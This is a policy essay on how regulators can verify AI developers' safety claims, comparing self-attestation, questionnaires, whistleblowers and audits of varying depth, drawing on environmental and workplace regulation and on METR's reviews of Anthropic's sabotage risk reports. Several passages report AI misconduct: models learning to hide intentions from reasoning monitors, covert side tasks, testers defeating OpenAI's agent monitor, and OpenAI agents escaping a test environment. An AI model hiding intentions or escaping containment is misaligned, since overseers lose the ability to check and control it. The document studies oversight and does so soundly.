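The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. It disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, although that test can detect an effect only through the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The plants also reported their own emissions, so members may have looked dirtier at the start because they counted more carefully. The programme may also have helped by turning public attention to the companies outside it. Still, the study found no sign that a signed yearly self-assessment made members clean up faster than their competitors.

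King and Lenox suggest that membership helped careless companies hide, because they could claim it just as careful ones did and outsiders found it harder to tell them apart. The codes contributed to this by setting no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste and emissions without stating how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. An AI developer could likewise do very little testing and still meet a safety framework that promises "appropriate testing".

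They contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspected American nuclear plants. It twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But nuclear operators faced little competition, so they had less to lose by being cautious than an AI developer racing to launch would.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's later research summary, the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, concludes that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

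### Companies that report themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy lowers fines for companies that report and correct their own violations. One part of a fine takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the other part is punishment. As Pfaff and colleagues describe, the EPA waives the whole punitive part if a company finds the violation through systematic audits of itself, reports it within 21 days without prompting, and corrects it within 60 days. The company must also cooperate and prevent a recurrence. If it finds the violation in some other way, the EPA waives 75% of the punitive part. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify.

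Suppose the invented developer's $50 million loss was made up of the $10 million it had saved and a $40 million punishment. Leaving aside the cost of correction, it would pay $10 million with the full waiver and $20 million with the 75% reduction. With three checks operating, it would expect to lose $11.5 million by staying silent, so only the full waiver would persuade it to come forward. If the questionnaire were the only check, neither offer would persuade it.

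This fits a 2007 draft by Toffel and Short, who found that companies mostly report their own violations when they fear being caught, for example after a recent inspection. By contrast, *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had reported themselves with 551 that had not, and found no evidence that inspections increased self-reporting. However, its comparison group consisted of companies that the authorities had caught breaking the law. Many of them had presumably been inspected too, so the comparison could easily miss an effect.

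Another problem is that companies choose which violations to admit. Pfaff and colleagues found that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and that self-reported violations were more likely than those the EPA found itself to concern paperwork rather than emissions.

Companies that report their own violations seem to behave better afterwards. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. They also report that regulators shifted enforcement away from these companies. In a 2008 version of the work, they found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records, where accidental toxic releases fell, but none among those with a history of problems. Companies chose whether to report, so some of the better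 ones may have been improving already.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when such promises lead to action, using American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when they and their competitors were under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because a company that promises reform to escape a particular penalty has got what it wanted once the regulator accepts the promise, whereas regular inspection keeps giving it a reason to follow through. Facilities with poor records were again less likely to keep their commitments, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

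An AI regulator that copied the EPA's policy would need to avoid rewarding minor confessions too generously. Otherwise, a developer could admit that it filed a risk summary late, earn a reputation for candour, and face less scrutiny over the tests it skipped.

### Employees who know the answer is false

The people who should have run a skipped test know it was skipped, even though an outside checker may never find out. Suppose 15 employees know that the invented developer signed a false statement, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 14%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 3%, the combined chance would be about 37%, well above the 20% at which the breach is no longer worthwhile. If only three people knew, the combined chance would be about 9%, even with that protection.

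A questionnaire can increase the number of employees who could recognize a false answer. One executive can sign a general statement alone, but an answer about test dates, results and release decisions usually needs several people's records. The regulator could also require the company to show the final answers to the staff who did the work, since employees can't report a false statement they haven't seen.

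Employees' decisions affect one another, and a company that punishes the first person to speak may silence the rest. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In more than 80% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee claimed to have been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. A ban on retaliation, such as the one in California's AI law for staff who manage serious safety risks, reduces the harm to whistleblowers but does not eliminate it.

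Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to report false claims. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of recovered public money, compared with 14% in other industries. However, health care differs in other ways, and the data cover only frauds that came to light. The head of security who received $851,000 in the MORSECORP case had a similar incentive, but an employee of a frontier developer may own shares worth far more and would put their value at risk by speaking up.

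### A question that someone can prove wrong

Liability and whistleblowers help little if the answer is too vague to be false. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to give the government information about training powerful models and the results of red-team tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order did not specify precisely what the reports had to contain.

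Take the question, "Do you test your models for biological weapons risks before release?" A checkable version would read:

> For each model version you released between 1 January and 30 June 2026, which test did you run on that exact version to check whether it would help with biological weapons, and which protocol did you follow? When did the test start and finish? What result would have stopped the release, and when did you set that limit? What was the result of every run, including abandoned ones? Which officer reviewed the results and approved the release? Where are the original records, and how long will you keep them?

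Each detail commits the company to something that a document or a witness could contradict.

| Detail | What someone could now disprove | Evidence that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company tested the model it released | Version numbers in the test files and the product |
| Test and protocol | Testers used the stated method | Their instructions, or a tester's account |
| Start and finish dates | The test ended before the release | Computer logs, timesheets, invoices |
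| Threshold and its date | The company set the limit before seeing the result | Meeting minutes, earlier drafts of the rule |
| Result of every run | No worse result exists | Computing records of an unlisted run, or an employee's copy |
| Responsible officer | This person saw the results and approved the release | Emails, the approval record, sworn testimony |
| Retained evidence | The records exist and support the answer | A request for the files |

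Requiring these details would help with error as well as fraud, because whoever fills in the version number has a good chance of noticing a mismatch before anyone signs. Leaving out a later test that went badly would also make the developer's answer false, whereas without the required details the answer would only be selective.

A determined liar could invent every entry, but the invented dates would have to match logs, invoices and minutes that other people hold, and altering those records would involve more employees in the lie. This matters most if the regulator sometimes asks for the records, for instance in random follow-up audits.

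Better wording can fix some of the faults that Chaudhury found in developers' public claims, such as ambiguity and incomplete descriptions of tests, but an outsider still can't repeat a test without access to the model or the records. Publishing everything would create new dangers. Kolt and colleagues propose giving details of a model's development only to governments, and sharing risk assessments with governments, independent experts and other participating developers. Developers would also provide the code and data behind their safety evaluations, and report when they failed to adopt internal safety procedures or when those procedures failed.

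The rewritten question lets the regulator see and challenge the choice of threshold and testers, though it does not establish whether the threshold was sensible or the testers skilled. A developer that ran no test can still answer truthfully by writing "none", and the regulator then learns that no test was run, which "yes, we take testing seriously" would have hidden.

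## What does an intensive audit find that a light check misses, and at what cost?

An intensive audit can establish whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether its staff followed the release rule, and whether it left out bad results. It may cost $1 million or more, roughly two to three times as much as a light audit. But even an intensive audit can produce a dishonest report. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

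### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. At AAL-1, an auditor tests one system for a few weeks and reads what the company supplies about it. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections and test samples of the hardware for tampering. The table summarises how Brundage and colleagues describe each level.

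| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What it can catch | What it can miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; company statements; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already in use |
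| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
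| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

Suppose the invented developer never ran its tests for biological weapons risks. An AAL-1 auditor would run some standard tests of its own. If the model gave no dangerous help, the auditor could truthfully report finding no problem, and the developer's false claim would go undetected. An AAL-2 auditor would also try to repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. If the developer's report described 30 tests and one was made up, an auditor who repeated ten at random would have a one in three chance of picking the made-up test. That is above the 20% at which skipping the tests is no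 longer worthwhile, so this audit could deter the breach on its own. Repeating only five tests would give a 17% chance, which is too low.

The calculation assumes that the developer has not forged records. Both lower levels are better at finding errors than fraud, so a company that fabricated convincing logs might pass at AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor could catch a company that tested the wrong version by mistake, because the auditor compares statistical patterns in the audited model with those in the model on sale.

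The lists of what each level can catch are expert judgements. A trial in which auditors at different levels looked for planted faults would provide firmer evidence. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing. The proposal's immediate recommendation is fairly modest, with AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems.

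### Money, time and secrecy

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as very uncertain.

At those prices, one AAL-1 audit for each of the 12 companies that had a safety framework in May 2025 would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million in total, and one AAL-2 audit for each at least $12 million. These fees would be trivial for the largest developers but could matter to a start-up, which may be one reason to set a lower minimum for frontier AI in general.

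For a large company, the fee for an audit may matter less than the disruption. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, meaning who decides what and who can stop a launch. It rates audits of models as the most expensive and disruptive, because they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Their findings also go out of date fastest, as people discover new ways around a model's safeguards. Audits of governance are cheaper, and their findings last longer. These are ratings of high, medium and low, not measured costs.

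A four-month audit could end after a newer model has replaced the one it covered, because major models come out about every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They would combine a governance review every six or twelve months with extra reviews after major releases and automatic monitoring of whatever changes from day to day.

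Giving outsiders access also creates more opportunities for leaks of valuable code or dangerous test results. Companies in other industries manage this risk by having auditors work on site, on monitored computers and under strict non-disclosure agreements. But these agreements can limit what auditors tell the public.

### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what it took on trust

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports. One from 2025 argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff worked on the review from 20 August to late October. They saw the full report, including passages Anthropic removed from the public version,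 as well as a draft critique by an internal team and samples of test data.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, much like a questionnaire. One answer concerned the reasoning that models like Claude often write out before they respond. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training rewards or penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to keep its intentions out of it. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

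Anthropic's first answer looks like an error that the company found because someone asked a second question. Nothing in METR's account suggests it was a lie. If METR had simply filed the checklist, the error would probably have gone uncorrected.

METR still had to trust Anthropic on several points. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power the newer models had used. It had only Anthropic's word that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of the company's framework. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which remain unpublished.

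METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the original issues. METR worked for ten weeks and used confidential documents, which resembles AAL-2, but it mostly assessed evidence that Anthropic had produced, which is closer to AAL-1.

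A later review, of Claude Opus 4.6, shows that a critical reader can find problems without gathering new evidence. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees surveyed believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of them had originally called this likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in the model's system card, so a careful light auditor could have raised the same objection.

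Anthropic disclosed other weaknesses to METR only in private correspondence, so readers of the public report could not have known about them. It said that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. It also said that an automated scan for training tasks that might encourage power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check found no sign that these were worse than the rest.

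METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't offer that kind of evidence before a release, which is when a decision to hold back the model would matter most.

Testing a safeguard directly can reveal more than reading about it. In October 2026, METR described an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise's value came from what the testers could do rather than its length, since it was no longer than a typical light audit.

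### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo would gain work from such access, but its argument fits the facts, because OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment, which a test of the finished product would not cover.

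In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too.

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Because the architecture is off limits, the arrangement falls short of AAL-3, under which an auditor can examine everything.

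METR's freedom to publish has also grown. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it only led METR to reword one minor issue. Companies that took part in an industry-wide study later that year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had no right to approve the text. Under the October agreement, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

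Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. So for a claim like the invented developer's, Anthropic can still keep the outside check from the public. Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, and that it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

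OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test specific safety claims, such as whether OpenAI's training gave models a reason to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. The fourth, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than auditing.

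These evaluators will have much less freedom than employees. If a staff member whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

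Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also makes the audit depend partly on self-attestation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a tester tells Apollo that a test was never run, and Apollo finds no record to prove it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the tester's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. An attentive reader might learn something from that refusal, but would not learn that the test was missing.

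Mowshowitz considers the programme valuable, partly because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo and Transluce announced their pilots in mid-November, so it is too early to judge whether having evaluators on site makes OpenAI more careful.

### Do companies behave better after an inspection?

The best evidence that a visit can change safety practice comes from Californian workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that state safety inspectors had visited at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not visited. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (Levine, 2012, testimony to a congressional committee). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced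 sales, employment or wages.

Random selection avoids the bias in most inspection data. The inspected workplaces also had fewer injuries, which matters more than a better form or a higher tax payment. Because the uninspected workplaces knew that an inspector might come too, the difference between the groups measures specific deterrence, beyond any general deterrence that affected both.

Some of the improvement may come from correcting problems rather than from deterrence. An inspector who finds an unguarded machine can order the owner to fix it, which prevents injuries even if the owner does not fear a penalty. METR's reviews had a similar effect when Anthropic corrected its report in response to questions.

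The study did not send letters or questionnaires to a third group, so it can't show that a visit works better than a light check. The visits also weren't intensive audits lasting months. A 9% fall is measurable only because minor injuries are common. If an audit cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 9%, nobody could detect the change in a dozen companies over a few years.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

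The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative on 473 factories over two years. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

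Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented convenient figures rather than making random mistakes. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

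The change in how auditors worked reduced pollution as well as improving the reports. The factories' emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary) compared with factories under the old system. This was a modest reduction on average, but the cuts were largest at the dirtiest factories.

Auditors under both systems could enter the factory and measure its smoke, so greater access does not explain the difference. The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the re-checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does show that direct evidence is of little use if the person who collects it has a reason to misreport it. Even a full financial audit can fail. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably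 did not exist.

AI evaluation today resembles Gujarat's old system in that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Reuters reports that before the October agreement, both had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. She asked what evaluators were leaving out of their reports as a result.

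According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it could lose more than the evaluation contract if it published a damaging report. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

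One proposal is for companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, supports this because she fears a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. Before that crisis, bond sellers could shop around for the credit rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit at AAL-3, but not at the lower levels they consider feasible now.

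A common fund would copy only one part of the Gujarat reform. A non-profit that pays its own staff still depends on the company for access, and the company can invite a gentler evaluator next time. Assigning evaluators at random would address this, but few organisations have the skills to evaluate AI models, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Regulators could more easily copy the re-checks, for example by having a second team repeat a few of the first team's tests. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter suggesting that companies give several groups the same access their own safety staff have, which would let one group notice what another had missed. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

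The new state laws deal with only part of the problem. Illinois will forbid financial conflicts of interest but let each developer hire its own auditor, and California will bar registered auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done only for show. In Gujarat, the law required audits under both systems, but the reports became honest only when the auditors no longer depended on the factories and knew that someone might check their figures.

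## Which claims can rest on light checks, and which need an intensive audit?

A light check is enough for a claim that outsiders can easily prove false, or one that would do little harm if it were false. An intensive audit is worth its price when only insiders know the truth and a false claim could hide a serious danger. The hypothetical developer's claim about its tests for biological weapons risks meets both conditions.

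### Who could prove the claim false?

Self-attestation is enough when a company claims to have published a document, because anyone can check and the company gains little by lying. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review, and a journalist can find out in minutes whether the framework is online. Outsiders can also grade what it promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero for outside verification of its safeguards, because its framework offered to show documents to outside testers but never said that the testers would verify the safeguards. Self-attestation works less well when the scope of a rule is unclear. Under New York City's law on hiring software, outsiders could see that an employer had posted no audit, but not whether the law required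 one.

A customer or tester can often check whether a safeguard works. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses every request to write a phishing email, but the model complies with 1 in 100. A tester who sends 300 requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one such email, if each request independently has that 1% chance of producing one. Skilled testers can disprove more technical claims too. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents in only three weeks.

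A safeguard that passes such a test may still have a weakness that only an expert would find, and a customer can test only the version on sale. Somebody also has to do the testing. Anyone could have checked Apple's privacy labels by installing the apps, yet most of the apps that claimed to collect no data still contacted tracking companies. A questionnaire about safeguards is therefore enough only if a regulator or customer sometimes tests the answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who do such testing in good faith.

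Only insiders know whether staff followed a release rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how inspectors could verify that a developer is following its safety case, a structured argument that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Inspectors might one day rerun some of the developer's computations and compare the results with what it reported. The technology for this is not mature, so a government that needed an answer soon would have to give inspectors extensive access, such as letting them read the developer's code.

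Verifying that a developer has no undisclosed model is harder still, because inspectors must look for something missing from the records. Brundage and colleagues expect even an AAL-2 audit to miss secret training runs. Finding them would require a reliable account of all the company's computing use, which is technically difficult to produce. Until AAL-3 audits become feasible, a regulator that doubts the developer's claim will depend largely on employees who are willing to talk.

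### How much harm would a false claim do?

Some claims that only insiders can disprove still don't justify an intensive audit. If a developer falsely claimed that all its staff had taken a yearly safety course, the lie would do little direct harm, so a regulator that spent $1 million checking it would waste its money. The table applies both tests to six claims, with ratings based on judgement rather than measurement.

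| Claim | Who could disprove it | Harm if false | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| We published our safety framework | Anyone | Low | Self-attestation |
| Our model refuses to write phishing emails | Customers | Moderate | Questionnaire, with occasional tests |
| Our safeguards block help with biological weapons | Skilled testers | Severe | Light audit with expert testing, repeated after major changes |
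| All our staff took a safety course | Insiders | Low | Self-attestation, with records kept |
| We followed our release rule for biological weapons risks | Insiders | Severe | Intensive audit |
| We have no undisclosed frontier model | Insiders | Severe | AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, when feasible |

A developer can make a claim easier to check by giving outsiders more evidence. For example, if it lets several groups test a model before release, those groups can check some of the developer's claims about the model's abilities without auditing the whole company.

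### The case for self-assessment

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports that the main arguments against compulsory audits were their cost, especially for smaller businesses, and the lack of standards.

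The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, in line with the later estimate for AAL-1. The Certification Working Group replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing AI. Both can be right, since a fee that is small for a frontier developer could consume a start-up's budget. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by requiring safety frameworks only from companies with revenue above $500 million.

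TechNet, a technology industry association, called compulsory outside audits premature. HRPA, which commented on AI in employment, said that no mature standards existed for evaluating bias and fairness. The White House accord of September 2026 promises external auditors but still sets no detailed technical standards for what they must test, according to National Law Review. The lack of standards is a stronger objection to audits that judge whether a model is safe enough than to audits that check whether a test took place, because an auditor can compare a test log with a signed statement without any industry standard.

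Other supporters of light checks doubt that governments would write good rules. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that voluntary frameworks adapt faster and that businesses should hire engineers instead of auditors and lawyers (ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024)). In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), the policy writer Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, conceded that the public relies mostly on faith in frontier developers as they automate AI research, but he still opposed imposing standards because he doubted that policymakers could design them well.

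Outside scrutiny could also lead companies to examine themselves less rigorously. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* warns that pressure to open internal evaluations to outsiders may have this effect. A safety team that expects a regulator to read its notes may write fewer of them. The EPA faced a similar concern about companies' environmental self-audits.

### The case against self-grading

The agency nevertheless concluded that self-assessments were unlikely to be enough, because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. One commenter called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest". The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, also considered voluntary evaluations insufficient. GovAI, a research organisation, wanted developers of the most general models to undergo outside audits before and after release. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan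 said the industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the state's "trust but verify" approach, said that transparency alone was not enough. It cited tobacco companies, which had distorted public understanding despite the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote this passage and warn that, without outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

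Some critics of self-assessment also doubt that audits will be enough. One commenter told the NTIA that the market probably rewards lax audits, so the government would have to both require audits and protect auditors' independence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors.

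Companies' positions have shifted. OpenAI told the NTIA that voluntary commitments should be enough on issues such as testing before release. By November 2026 it was backing the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers.

### Trust, but verify

The NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* recommends a combination in which companies' disclosures support independent evaluations, which in turn lead to consequences such as liability. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend a similar combination in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In their account, companies design their own risk practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and the state gathers evidence that helps it write better rules later. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined AI companies or California's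 government.

The approach answers the objection that nobody yet knows what to require. But a government that relies only on companies' own statements will learn mostly what they choose to disclose. The need for evidence is therefore also a reason to do a few intensive audits early, which would show how far those statements can be trusted.

California's expert panel went further in November, recommending that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

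The panel also proposed funding a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The surcharge would add more to the price of a deep audit than to the price of a light one, so it would push developers slightly towards light audits where the law let them choose.

### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators in other fields have long had to decide when to trust a company and when to be strict with it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of *Responsive Regulation*, propose that a regulator start with persuasion and escalate only if the company does not cooperate. In their example, the steps after persuasion are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the permanent loss of a licence. They draw the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. If the company starts to comply,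 the regulator becomes lenient again.

Their argument rests on the claim that managers have mixed motives. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched nursing home inspections, where he often saw managers agree to costly improvements even though the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Other managers exploited any leniency. A regulator that relies only on persuasion therefore invites these managers to cheat, but constant punishment antagonises the cooperative ones. This evidence comes from fieldwork, not experiments, so it does not show how common each motive is.

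An AI regulator could build a similar pyramid of checks, with a questionnaire at the bottom, then follow-up questions, a light audit and, at the top, an intensive audit. Most developers would face only the lighter checks if they cooperated.

But a regulator can escalate only after it notices a problem. If the invented developer lied convincingly about its biological tests, the questionnaire would give the regulator no reason to escalate, and the developer would stay at the bottom with a clean record. Waiting is also riskier where a single breach could be catastrophic. The regulator therefore can't wait for a bad answer before looking more closely at claims that only insiders can disprove and that could hide severe harm.

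The penalties need intermediate steps too. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator whose only strong power is to close a business will rarely dare to use it, and that companies know this. They also describe companies that push a breach so far that the profit exceeds any available penalty. California could face both problems if it added the panel's proposed emergency shutdown power to SB 53 without raising the $1 million fine. The EU has more intermediate steps, including formal requests, its own tests of models and much larger fines.

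The chapter also gives a reason to prefer visits to forms. Inspectors in American and Australian nursing homes rarely finished a visit without a useful tip from staff, and friendly inspectors heard more than stern ones. Some managers even directed inspectors to problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. A visit would give an AI developer's safety team a similar chance to speak privately with an inspector, which a questionnaire does not.

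### Six light audits or three deeper ones?

A regulator with a fixed budget has to choose between checking many developers lightly and a few thoroughly. Suppose it oversees ten developers and has $3 million. It could buy six AAL-1 audits at $500,000 each or three AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, and it picks which developers to audit at random. The detection rates below are invented, since nobody has measured how often audits at either level catch false claims.

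| | Six AAL-1 audits | Three AAL-2 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a developer gets an audit | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that an audit catches a fraud | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of catching a given developer's fraud | 6% | 15% |
| Chance that an audit catches an error | 40% | 60% |
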